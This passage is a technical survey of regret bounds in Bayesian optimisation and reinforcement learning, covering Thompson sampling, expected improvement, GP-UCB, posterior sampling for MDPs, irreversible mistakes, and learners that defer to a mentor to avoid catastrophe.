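with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 1%, the factor falls from 100 to 10. They also show that no analysis can reduce it to a power of log(1/δ) in general.

Their example has two actions. Each mean reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 1/2, and the noise has variance 1. For some constant c > 0, Thompson sampling then has

P(R_T ≥ T/2) ≥ c/T^17.

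The disaster needs three things to happen together.

1. Action 1 has a mean reward of at least 4√(log T), and action 2 is better still by at least 1. The probability of this falls like a power of T, and its lower bound supplies the factor of 1/T^17.
2. The running average of the noise never falls below −1 during the first half of the game. This has a constant probability.
3. The learner happens to start with action 1. It sees astonishingly high rewards, but because the correlation is 1/2 it raises its estimate for action 2 only half as much. Its chance of drawing a world in which action 2 is better soon falls below 1/T per round, so with constant probability it takes action 1 throughout the first half and loses at least 1 each time.

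At T = 10,000, the threshold in the first condition is 12.1. The learner's estimates settle near 12.1 for action 1 and 6.1 for action 2, with a standard deviation of 0.87 for action 2. The learner would sample a world in which action 2 is better roughly once in a trillion rounds.

The example rules out a regret bound of √T times powers of log T and log(1/δ) that holds with probability 1 − δ for every δ. At δ = c/(2T^17), log(1/δ) is only about 17 log T, so such a bound would be below T/2 for long horizons. The regret would then reach T/2 with probability at most c/(2T^17), but in the example this probability is at least c/T^17. A bound proportional to 1/√δ is not ruled out, because at this δ it is far larger than T.

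The limitation is theoretical, because the example needs a mean reward of 12.1, which is more than twelve prior standard deviations above zero and occurs less than once in 10³³ draws. The gap between the example and the upper bound is also wide, and Takeno and Iwazaki do not know the best dependence on δ. The comparison with GP-UCB is also slightly uneven, since GP-UCB takes δ as an input and explores more when δ is small. Takeno and Iwazaki conjecture that every method that does not take δ as an input has the same weakness, and that Thompson sampling would overcome it with a widened posterior.

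The result also contradicts two 2025 papers by Bayrooti and colleagues, which reported a bound for Thompson sampling that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. Takeno and Iwazaki attribute the conflict to a step taken from proofs for fixed functions. The step compares a quantity with its conditional average and may fail when f is random.

### Expected improvement

One of the most widely used rules in practice is expected improvement, which Jonas Mockus proposed in the 1970s. It compares each point with an incumbent b, the best value found so far, and evaluates the point with the largest average gain over it:

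EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − b, 0)] = (m(x) − b) · Φ(z) + s(x) · φ(z), with z = (m(x) − b)/s(x).

Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. In the earlier example, if the incumbent is the highest posterior mean, 0.98, the expected improvement is 0.06 at the point already evaluated and 0.09 far away from it. Its maximum is 0.165, at 0.18. GP-UCB would move twice as far from the evaluated point.

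Proofs for expected improvement came late because the rule has no explicit confidence width. The learner may pick a point whose posterior mean is well below b, and the GP-UCB argument does not limit how far below. For decades, researchers obtained regret bounds only for modified versions with extra parameters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, analysed the unmodified rule with noisy observations of a random function. With noise, the posterior standard deviation cannot fall to zero after finitely many rounds, so some point always has at least a certain amount of expected improvement. The chosen point has at least as much, so its mean cannot be too many standard deviations below b.

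The result depends on the incumbent b. If b is the highest posterior mean, either over the whole region or over the points evaluated so far, the regret is sublinear. The bound is T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors for the squared exponential kernel, and T^0.82 for the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in two dimensions. These bounds are much weaker than those for GP-UCB, but the difference may be due to the proof rather than the rule.

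If b is instead the highest noisy observation, there is no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove only that either the regret is sublinear or the simple regret falls quickly. Noise inflates this incumbent. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the highest of 10,000 observations of a single point is typically almost 4 above the point's true value. The learner then measures improvement against a level that may be higher than the true value of every point. Users with noisy data therefore have a theoretical reason to prefer one of the other two incumbents.

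*Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound of order √(T γ_T log T) for a fixed function evaluated without noise. The bound holds when the software adds a small positive constant to the diagonal of K, as many packages do for numerical stability.

### Parallel evaluation and drifting functions

Laboratories often run many experiments at once, so the learner must choose a point before seeing the results of the last Q. Its posterior is therefore wider than it would be with those results, and in older proofs this multiplied the regret bound by a factor that grows with Q, such as √Q. One remedy was to begin with a long phase of pure exploration, but this works badly in practice.

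Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, show that for a version of Thompson sampling with a widened posterior, the delay adds a term to the regret but does not multiply it, even without any such phase. For the squared exponential kernel, this term is of order Q · (log Q)^(d+1), which does not grow with T. The result is for fixed functions, and the bounds they list for functions drawn from a Gaussian process still contain a factor that multiplies the regret.

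If the function drifts, old observations become less useful and the learner can never stop exploring. In 2016, Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher studied a model in which fresh randomness replaces a fraction ε of the function's variance in every round. They proved that every learner's Bayesian regret is at least of order εT, so it grows in proportion to the horizon T however smooth the function is.

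## How close are the Bayesian optimisation bounds to the best possible?

The upper bounds for GP-UCB and Thompson sampling do not rule out a much better method. The best possible regret depends on what the learner may assume about the unknown function f. Most of the bounds above assume that f is a random draw from a known Gaussian process. Much of the literature instead assumes that f is fixed and not too rough, and the best possible regret is then higher.

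### Random functions and fixed functions

A continuous kernel on a closed, bounded region splits into components, which are basic functions φ_1, φ_2, … with variances λ_1, λ_2, … that shrink towards zero. A draw from the Gaussian process has the form

f = Z_1 · √λ_1 · φ_1 + Z_2 · √λ_2 · φ_2 + …,

where the Z_i are independent standard normal variables. A fixed function has ordinary numbers a_i in their place, and its norm is

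‖f‖ = √(a_1² + a_2² + …).

The functions with finite norm form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The fixed-function assumption is that ‖f‖ is at most some number B. Methods such as GP-UCB still compute the posterior mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), but use them only as an estimate of f(x) and a measure of its error.

Neither assumption implies the other. The squared norm of a random draw is Z_1² + Z_2² + …, where each term is 1 on average. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels have infinitely many components, so under them the sum is infinite and a draw lies outside the function space with probability 1. A bound on Bayesian regret could therefore hold even if the method did badly on every function in that space. The two assumptions overlap only when the kernel has finitely many components, as in the linear model.

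Functions in the space are smoother than random draws, with roughly d/2 more derivatives for a Matérn kernel. Their worst-case regret is still higher because the worst function can change with the horizon T, so its peak can be at a scale just too fine for T noisy evaluations to resolve. A random draw does not change with T, and its highest peak usually stands out once T is large.

### Random functions in one dimension

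Scarlett (2018) proved in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension* that, for random functions on an interval, the best possible regret is at least of order √T and at most of order √(T log T). The result covers the squared exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with ν above 2. The lower bound was the first for noisy Bayesian optimisation with random functions, and its proof reduces the search for the maximum to a test between two hypotheses.

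1. Draw a function on the slightly longer interval from −Δ to 1 + Δ, then shift it left or right by Δ with equal probability. The kernel depends only on distances, so the shifted function, cut to the interval from 0 to 1, is still a draw from the same Gaussian process.
2. Show the learner the unshifted function. This extra information can only help, and it leaves one unknown, the direction of the shift.
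3. The two possible peaks are 2Δ apart, and the function falls off quadratically around its peak. Every point is therefore worse than the maximum by at least order Δ² in one of the two worlds.
4. At a distance D from the midpoint between the peaks, the two functions differ by at most order ΔD + Δ². A learner that stays within about Δ of the midpoint gains at most order Δ⁴/σ² nats per round. If it moves further out, it gains up to order Δ²D²/σ² nats but loses order D², so each nat costs it a regret of order σ²/Δ².
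5. Set Δ to a small constant times (σ²/T)^(1/4). A learner that stays near the peaks then gains too little information in T rounds to determine the direction, and its regret is of order TΔ² = σ√T. Buying the information further out also costs order σ²/Δ² = σ√T.

With noise variance 0.025 and T = 10,000, the shift is about 0.04 and the regret is about 16, ignoring constants. The learner incurs this regret even though it knows the function's exact shape.

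The upper bound comes from Scarlett's elimination method, which works in stages and halves its margin of error η in each. A stage takes on the order of σ²(log T)/η² evaluations, and each evaluation in the next stage adds at most 4η to the regret. The last stage dominates the total and ends when η is about σ√((log T)/T), which gives a regret of order σ√(T log T). Scarlett does not expect this method to do well in practice.

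Both bounds hold for most draws of f, but not all. The lower bound still implies that the Bayesian regret is at least of order √T, because regret is never negative. But the upper bound, like the √T rate for GP-UCB, does not limit the Bayesian regret. The proof of the lower bound also requires the maximum to lie inside the interval, which becomes unlikely if the function varies very slowly.

Scarlett only sketches the argument for higher dimensions. Shifting the function along one coordinate should again give a √T lower bound, but this bound does not grow with d, while the constant in the upper bound grows exponentially or faster in d. For Matérn kernels with ν of 2 or less, the proofs fail because random draws need not have the second derivative that makes a peak quadratic.

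### A bump hidden in one of many places

*Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) gives the standard lower bound for fixed functions. Its proof uses functions that are nearly flat, with one small bump somewhere. For the Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, the argument is as follows, leaving out constants.

1. Give the bump height 2ε and width w. A grid with spacing w offers M = (1/w)^d places for it. Any point is within ε of the maximum for at most one of these places.
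2. The norm of the bump is about ε/w^ν, so halving the width multiplies the norm by 2^ν. The limit B on the norm allows a width of (ε/B)^(1/ν), which gives M = (B/ε)^(d/ν) places.
3. Until the learner finds the bump, it loses at least ε per round. Detecting a bump at one place takes about σ²/ε² evaluations, so searching all of them takes about Mσ²/ε².
4. Choose ε so that T rounds are just too few. With B = σ = 1, this means T = ε^(−(2 + d/ν)), or ε = T^(−ν/(2ν+d)).
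5. The regret is then about

   Tε = T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)).

This is the √(KT) lower bound for K unrelated actions, with the K actions replaced by M possible bump locations, where M grows with the horizon. In one dimension with ν = 3, the exponent is 4/7, or 0.571, compared with 0.5 for random functions. At a million rounds, the calculation gives a bump of height about 0.005 that could be in any of seven places, and a regret of about 2,700, compared with √T = 1,000 for random functions. The ratio between the two rates is T^(1/14), which grows slowly.

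A bump that is exactly zero outside a small area has infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so Scarlett and colleagues instead use a bump whose tails cover the whole region. The tails fade so fast that the learner gains little information from evaluations far from the peak.

### Which methods reach the lower bound for fixed functions

The lower bound for the Matérn kernel equals √(T·γ_T) up to logarithmic factors, where γ_T is the maximum information gain. The proofs for GP-UCB and Thompson sampling reach only γ_T · √T, because their confidence bounds are wider. For a random function, the posterior gives the exact distribution of f(x), and a logarithmic multiplier of s(x) is enough. For a fixed function and normal noise of known variance, the standard multiplier after n evaluations is

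B + √(2γ_n + 2 log(1/δ)).

The extra √γ_n accounts for the learner choosing each point after seeing earlier noisy observations. Because of this dependence, errors that would otherwise tend to cancel can add up.

Several methods avoid the problem by working in stages. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (Ma, Chen and Scarlett, 2026) lists SupKernelUCB, from 2013, and later methods based on domain shrinking, experimental design and batched elimination. Batched elimination is the simplest.

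1. Within a batch, always evaluate the remaining point with the largest posterior variance. The variance does not depend on the observed values, so the choices are independent of the noise in that batch.
2. At the end of the batch, compute confidence bounds from its data alone. Because of this independence, they need no √γ_n.
3. Remove every point whose upper bound is below another point's lower bound, and start the next batch with the rest.

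After a batch of N evaluations, each remaining point has regret of at most about √(γ_T/N) per round. If the next batch has √(TN) evaluations, it adds at most about √(T·γ_T) to the total regret, whatever N is. For T = 10,000, this rule gives batches of 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 evaluations. The number of batches grows only as log log T. Ma and colleagues also show that letting the learner choose batch sizes as it goes essentially does not improve the best possible rate.

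The table gives the exponent of T in the proven upper bounds for ν = 2.5, leaving out logarithmic factors. The exponents for staged methods match the lower bound.

| Dimension | Random functions | Fixed functions, staged methods | Fixed functions, GP-UCB and Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.833 | Above 1 |

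In five or more dimensions, the standard bound for GP-UCB is therefore no better than the trivial one. Whitehouse and colleagues showed in 2023 that GP-UCB has sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels if the assumed noise variance increases with the horizon.

*Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same rate as older analyses of Thompson sampling. It gives each observation only fractional weight, as earlier work did for linear rewards. The proof bounds expected regret directly and needs no grid over the region. For the squared exponential kernel, the bound is √T up to logarithms. For the Matérn kernel, it is γ_T · √T, which is T^0.643 in one dimension with ν = 3, compared with the lower bound of T^0.571.

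Nobody has shown whether GP-UCB's regret is this high or the proof is loose. Vakili and colleagues asked in 2021 whether the √γ_n in the confidence bounds could shrink to a logarithmic factor. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that no such improvement holds for all kernels. The proof combines a linear kernel with a periodic one on a two-dimensional region and constructs a rule that picks points based on earlier observations. Under this rule, with probability at least 6/11, the error at one point fixed in advance is of order √γ_n posterior standard deviations. The question remains open for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels. The result also does not show that GP-UCB has high regret, because GP-UCB chooses points by a different rule.

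*On Improved Regret Bounds in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of √(T·γ_T), up to logarithms, for both GP-UCB and Thompson sampling on fixed functions. Its confidence bound has no √γ_n term and requires no special assumption about the kernel. The result is in doubt, and the proof appears to treat the evaluated points as independent of the noise, which is true within a batch but not for these two methods.

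### The squared exponential kernel

Under the squared exponential kernel, the bounds differed by a power of log T. Staged methods have regret of order √(T · (log T)^d), apart from logarithmic factors whose powers do not grow with d, while the hidden-bump argument gives a lower bound of only √(T · (log T)^(d/2)). The ratio is (log T)^(d/4). At d = 20, which practitioners commonly consider manageable, this is the fifth power of log T, or about 66,000 when T = 10,000. Neither bound is informative at that horizon, since (log T)^(d/2) is over four billion, so the gap concerned the theory of long horizons.

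Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, closed it for functions on the surface of a sphere by finding narrower bumps with the same norm. On a circle, the bump is a scaled version of

1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ + … + 2 cos Nθ,

where θ is the angle from the peak. Its width is about 1/N. In higher dimensions, spherical harmonics, the analogues of these waves on a sphere, take the place of the cosines.

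The number of waves N is limited by how fast the variances of the components fall. On the sphere, the component of degree n has a variance of roughly n^(−n), so the norm stays below B as long as N log N is at most about log(B/ε). This allows N to be about log(B/ε) divided by its own logarithm. The older bumps have a width of about 1/√(log(B/ε)), which leaves far fewer places to hide one. With about N^d places, the lower bound becomes

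√(T · (log T / log log T)^d).

The extra log log T does not create a new gap, because Iwazaki also proved that γ_T grows at most like (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d, which lowers the upper bound by the same factor. The bounds still differ by logarithmic factors that do not grow with d. A similar construction he tried on a cube gave only the old rate.

In October 2026, Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, removed the restriction to spheres. For every continuous, non-constant kernel on a closed, bounded region, they proved that the worst-case regret is at least of order √(T·γ_T/log T). Instead of looking for a bump that suits each kernel, they start from the way of spreading T evaluations that reveals the most about f. The effective dimension of this design is

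d_T = Σ_j λ_j / (λ_j + σ²/(B²T)),

where λ_j is now the weight of direction j in the design. A direction counts as about 1 if T evaluations can measure it and as about 0 if they cannot. The main case, for d_T of at least 4, has four steps.

1. For each point z in the design, construct a function f_z with norm at most B that peaks at z with height h = (σ/4)·√(d_T/T). Pick z at random with the design's weights.
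2. Suppose the learner faces a function that is zero everywhere. At any point, the average of f_z² over z is at most σ²/(16T). Over T rounds, the data therefore differ from those under f_z by at most 1/32 of a nat on average.
3. The average of f_z at any point is at most σ/(4√T), which is at most h/2. A learner with no information about z thus loses at least h/2 per round.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, 1/32 of a nat can make up for at most half of this loss. The regret is at least Th/4 = (σ/16)·√(T·d_T).

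The theorem follows because d_T is at least 2γ_T divided by 1 + log(1 + B²T/σ²). No proof could remove the logarithm for every kernel, because with finitely many points γ_T grows like log T while the minimax regret grows like √T. For Matérn kernels with ν below 2, the logarithm does disappear, and Ma and Scarlett give an upper bound that matches √(T·γ_T) up to a constant. For the squared exponential kernel on a cube, their theorem gives the same rate that Iwazaki found on the sphere.

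### Evaluation without noise

The lower bounds above are weak when a function returns exact values, as a deterministic simulation does, because they shrink with the noise. Scarlett's bound for random functions, for example, is of order 1 + σ√T.

GP-UCB is simpler when the function is fixed and evaluations have no noise. The true value f(x) always lies within B · s(x) of m(x), so the learner evaluates the point with the highest m(x) + B · s(x) and loses at most 2B · s(x_t) in round t. Roughly, if n evaluations are evenly spread in d dimensions, every point is within about n^(−1/d) of one of them, and under a Matérn kernel s(x) is at most about n^(−ν/d). The sum of n^(−ν/d) over all n is finite if ν > d.

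*Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves upper bounds of this form for any sequence of points the learner chooses.

| Kernel | Regret of GP-UCB without noise |
|---|---|
| Squared exponential, or Matérn with ν above d | Bounded |
| Matérn with ν = d | (log T)² |
| Matérn with ν below d | T^((d−ν)/d), up to logarithms |

Li and Scarlett proved a matching lower bound in 2024 for the noise-free setting with ν below d. At ν = d their lower bound is only a constant, although Vakili had conjectured log T. Earlier proofs for GP-UCB without noise gave T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), the same rate as with noise. For ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, the new analysis replaces T^0.643 with a constant that depends on B, the length scale and the size of the region. For the same ν in ten dimensions, the exponent is still 0.75, because the learner has to search a large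 space even when every measurement is exact. The best methods under noise have an exponent of 0.833.

The result also brings the theory closer to observed performance. Two staged methods already had nearly optimal guarantees, but GP-UCB had lower average regret than both over 3,000 simulated runs in two dimensions.

In 2012, de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi showed that regret can also be bounded when optimising random functions without noise, under conditions similar to Scarlett's. Grünewälder and colleagues proved lower bounds in 2010 showing that this does not hold for every kernel.

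## What changes when actions have lasting effects, and when is linear regret unavoidable?

In every problem so far, a learner's action has affected its reward and its knowledge but not what it could earn later. A chess move or a medical treatment also changes the situation in which the learner makes its next choice. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, in which the learner is always in one of S states. When it takes one of K actions, it receives a random reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The learner sees its current state but does not know the probabilities.

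### Problems that start afresh

Suppose the process returns to its starting state after every τ steps. Each run of τ steps is an episode, and L episodes make up T = τL rounds. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) applies Thompson sampling to whole episodes.

1. At the start of an episode, draw one complete process from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for the drawn process.
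3. Follow that policy for the whole episode, then update the posterior.

Keeping the same draw for a whole episode matters when exploration takes several steps. Suppose the only unknown reward is ten steps away, and half of the drawn processes make the trip worthwhile. A learner that follows one draw per episode completes the trip in half of its episodes, while one that redraws at every step, and goes forward with probability 1/2 each time, completes it about once in 1,000 episodes.

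Malcolm Strens proposed posterior sampling for reinforcement learning in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* that its Bayesian regret under any prior is at most of order τS√(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. Their proof extends the argument for Thompson sampling with K actions.

1. As for linear rewards, the expected regret of an episode equals the reward that the learner's policy would earn in the drawn process minus the reward it earns in the true one, because the two processes have the same distribution given the record.
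2. This difference is a sum of one-step errors along the path that the learner actually takes. Each is an error in the predicted reward or in the predicted value of the next state.
3. After n tries of an action in a state, the drawn and true probabilities of the S next states differ by order √(S/n) in total. The remaining steps are worth at most τ, so the error is of order τ√(S/n).
4. There are SK pairs of a state and an action. Adding up 1/√n over all visits gives order √(SKT), as for SK separate actions, and the total is τ√S · √(SKT) = τS√(KT).

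In their simulations, PSRL had much lower regret than UCRL2, an optimistic method with a similar guarantee.

Step 3 gives a looser bound than necessary. The predicted value of the next state is an average over S states. If the value of each state were fixed in advance, the errors in the S probabilities would largely cancel. But the learner computes these values from the same draw as the probabilities, so their errors can be correlated, and allowing for the worst combination adds a factor of √S. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) removed this factor for priors in which the next-state probabilities of each state-action pair are independent of those of other pairs and follow a Dirichlet distribution, the many-outcome version of the Beta distribution.

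*Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2023) uses the information ratio instead. It lets the probabilities differ from step to step within an episode, which gives the learner more to learn. The bound is λ√(τSKT), up to logarithms, where λ measures how much the best achievable reward varies between states. λ is at most τ + 1, and at most D + 1 if the learner can get from any state to any other in D steps. The bound requires independent priors for the different steps, and it holds only after a number of episodes that depends on the prior and may be large.

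Goo and Hong proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) that unmodified PSRL has regret of order τ√(SKT), up to logarithmic factors, under every prior, even if the probabilities differ from step to step. This is the minimax rate for such problems. Their proof compares both the drawn and the true process with the observed frequencies of next states, which splits the error in step 3 into three parts.

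- The drawn probabilities minus the observed frequencies, weighted by the state values of the drawn process.
- The observed frequencies minus the true probabilities, weighted by the true state values.
- The observed frequencies minus the true probabilities, weighted by the difference between the two sets of values.

In the first two parts, fixing the process also fixes the values, so the errors cancel as usual. Only the last part needs the extra √S, and that part shrinks as the sampled process becomes more like the true one.

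The table compares the bounds for 10 states, 4 actions and 100,000 episodes of 20 steps each, ignoring constants and logarithms. The maximum possible regret is 2 million.

| Result | Main conditions | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Same probabilities at every step | τS√(KT) | 566,000 |
| *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* | Same probabilities at every step, independent Dirichlet priors | τ√(SKT) | 179,000 |
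| Moradipari and colleagues | Independent priors, many episodes | λ√(τSKT) | 840,000 for λ = 21, 160,000 for λ = 4 |
| Goo and Hong | Any prior | τ√(SKT) | 179,000 |

Goo and Hong's full bound has a second term of order S²Kτ², which does not grow with the number of episodes apart from logarithmic factors. In the example it is 160,000, nearly as large as the main term. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the minimax rate is lower by a factor of √τ, and their theorem does not show that PSRL achieves this lower rate.

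### Returning instead of resetting

A reset limits the damage from any mistake to the rest of the episode. The learner can do without resets if it can always find its way back. In a communicating process, the learner can get from any state to any other by following some policy. The diameter D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, using the quickest policy for each pair. A bad move sets the learner back by at most about D rounds. In such processes, UCRL2 has regret of order DS√(KT), up to logarithms, and no learner can guarantee less than order √(DSKT). *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) gives a method inspired by PSRL with near-optimal worst-case regret in communicating processes without episodes.

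### The one-way door

Now suppose the learner is in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per round. A door leads to another room, which gives a reward of either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability. The learner cannot come back through the door.

Someone who knew what lay behind the door would enter if it were good and stay if it were bad, earning 0.5 · T + 0.5 · 0.5T = 0.75T on average. A learner without that knowledge earns 0.5 per round while it stays. If it enters, it earns either 1 or 0 in every round from then on, which also averages 0.5. Every policy therefore earns 0.5T on average and has a Bayesian regret of exactly 0.25T, or 2,500 at T = 10,000.

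Worst-case regret is no lower. A learner that enters at the start with probability q has regret 0.5T · (1 − q) if the door is good and 0.5T · q if it is bad, and the larger of the two is at least 0.25T. No other policy can have worst-case regret below 0.25T either, because Bayesian regret never exceeds worst-case regret.

In the two-world proof for bandits, the hardest gap shrinks like 1/√T, because a learner would detect a larger one in time. In the room example, the gap is 0.5 at every horizon, and the KL divergence between the two worlds is zero until the learner chooses. If the learner could come back, it would enter for one round and lose 0.5 if the door were bad, so its Bayesian regret would be 0.25 instead of 2,500. If returning took 100 rounds without reward, the regret would be about 25.

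The linear regret in this problem measures the value of information that the learner cannot get safely. It does not come from a mistake, because all policies are Bayes-optimal.

With other priors, regret depends heavily on the policy. Suppose the door is good with probability 10%. Staying has a Bayesian regret of 0.05T, or 500 at T = 10,000. Thompson sampling enters when it draws the good world, which has probability 10% in each round. Staying provides no evidence against the good world, so this probability never falls, and the learner enters after about ten rounds. Its regret is close to 0.45T, or 4,500.

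*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with no safe choice. One of two actions yields reward 1 for as long as the learner keeps taking it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The learner doesn't know which is which, so any strategy has linear regret in at least one of the two possible environments.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

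When a learner can make irreversible mistakes, its guarantee has to be weaker. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies environments in which rewards and observations can depend on the entire history. It assumes only that the true environment belongs to a countable class and has positive prior probability. The learner weights future rewards with a discount function. It draws an environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment until nearly all of the remaining weight has passed, and then draws again.

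The theorem guarantees that the learner's expected shortfall, compared with the best policy from its current position, tends to zero. The learner can still make irreversible mistakes, because the comparison ignores reward lost through earlier actions. For example, if the learner goes through a door behind which every action gives zero reward, its shortfall is zero from then on because every policy is optimal there.

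For sublinear regret, they add a recoverability condition. The condition compares a learner that has followed the best policy from the start with one that has followed any other policy, however bad, for t − 1 rounds. The difference between the best discounted rewards the two can expect from round t onwards must tend to zero as t grows. The one-way door violates this condition because a learner behind the bad door can expect a reward of 0 per round, while one in the room can expect 0.5.

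Whether the condition holds also depends on the discount function. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, the next 458 rounds always carry 99% of the weight. The time the learner has to make up for a mistake therefore never grows, and even processes in which it can return to every state usually violate the condition. With weights proportional to exp(−√t)/√t, the next 940 rounds or so carry 99% of the weight at round 10,000, and about the next 9,200 do at round one million, so a detour of fixed length matters less and less. The theorem gives no rate for the regret because the class of environments is so broad.

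### Why exploring everything risks ruin

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this weaker standard is dangerous. They consider agents that become optimal, from their current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. If such an agent's prospects in the true environment do not approach the maximum possible reward, then for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually has no recurring opportunity to bring it about. They call an agent that has lost every opportunity to destroy itself incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state.

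The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times. There is an environment that matches the true one up to that point but gives maximum reward for ever after the next try. All the agent's data fit this environment. An agent that becomes optimal in every computable environment must therefore try again, and by the same argument it tries infinitely often.
2. If each try has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving tends to zero. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per try, it survives 1,000 tries with probability 37% and 10,000 tries with probability 0.005%.

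The result applies to three agents from the literature, including a version of Thompson sampling, even without the assumption about maximum reward. It depends on requiring optimality in every computable environment, however implausible. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a child who wonders whether he would fly if he jumped from a great height, and who can never rule it out without jumping.

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop trying an uncertain action and so have linear regret in some worlds. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. An uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2 it gives 0 for ever. The discount factor is 0.9. Trying the uncertain action in the first round, then returning to the safe one if it fails, is worth 0.5875 per round, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries the uncertain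 action at round 100 and it fails, the probability that it will ever give a reward of 1 is only 1/103. Any further try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent stops trying. Its regret grows linearly in the worlds where the uncertain action starts to give a reward of 1 later, as with the incomplete learning described earlier.

### Asking a mentor

The learner can ask an advisor instead of trying a dangerous action itself. Suppose the learner at the one-way door can hand the choice in any round to an advisor, who never enters a bad door and enters a good one with probability 10% each time. If the door is good, the learner waits about ten rounds for the advisor to enter and loses about 5 in reward. After the advisor has declined 88 times, the probability that the door is good is about 1 in 10,000, and the learner can stop asking. The Bayesian regret over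 10,000 rounds is then about 2.5 instead of 2,500.

Kosoy proves a general result of this kind. There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner knows a finite list of possible processes, each paired with a possible advisor. In every state, the advisor must avoid any action that destroys long-term value and take an optimal action with at least some fixed probability. The method is a modified version of PSRL.

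- The learner takes the action it wants only if the advisor might also take it in that state under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose.
- The learner deletes hypotheses whose posterior probability falls below a threshold.

With discount factor α, let N = 1/(1−α) be the average length of the equivalent game. The regret bound is then of order N^(3/4), with about N^(1/4) requests for help. The factors multiplying N^(3/4) are so large that, with ten hypotheses, four actions and a 10% chance that the advisor's action is optimal, the bound is below the trivial limit only when N exceeds about 32 million.

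Cohen and colleagues don't restrict the agent to a finite list, and instead give it a prior over all computable environments and over its mentor's possible policies. The agent, called Mentee, is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the agent is idealised because nobody can compute its posterior exactly.

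*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior. In each round the learner sees a situation described by n numbers, and the learner's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner never observes payoffs, and its only feedback comes from asking a mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds without catastrophe minus the learner's.

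The analysis assumes that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations, so that copying advice for a situation at distance r raises the probability of catastrophe in that round by at most Lr, for some constant L. Even with this assumption, for any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, there are problems in which regret tends to 1.

To see why, suppose situations are random points between 0 and 1, and L = 1. Divide the interval into 31,623 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1/63,246 in the middle. Advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that plays a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least about 97% of the sections. It guesses wrong in nearly half of the rounds, at an average risk of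 about 1/126,000 each time, so it has only about a 2% chance of getting through the whole game, which the mentor always does.

The mentor's policy must therefore come from a known class that is not too complicated. Plaut and colleagues require the class to have finite VC dimension if the situations are sufficiently random, or finite Littlestone dimension if an opponent chooses them. Both measure how many patterns of advice a class can produce. The learner mostly follows a standard prediction method and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already recommended the action it is about to take in a similar enough situation. The prediction method limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity rule limits the risk of each one.

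Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner's regret over T rounds is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions it asks is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For n = 1 and a million rounds, it makes about 100 mistakes with a risk of at most 0.0001 each, so its regret is 0.01, and it asks about 100,000 questions. For n = 10 and the same number of rounds, its regret is 0.52 and it asks about 720,000 questions, so the guarantee is of little use unless a few numbers are enough to describe a situation.

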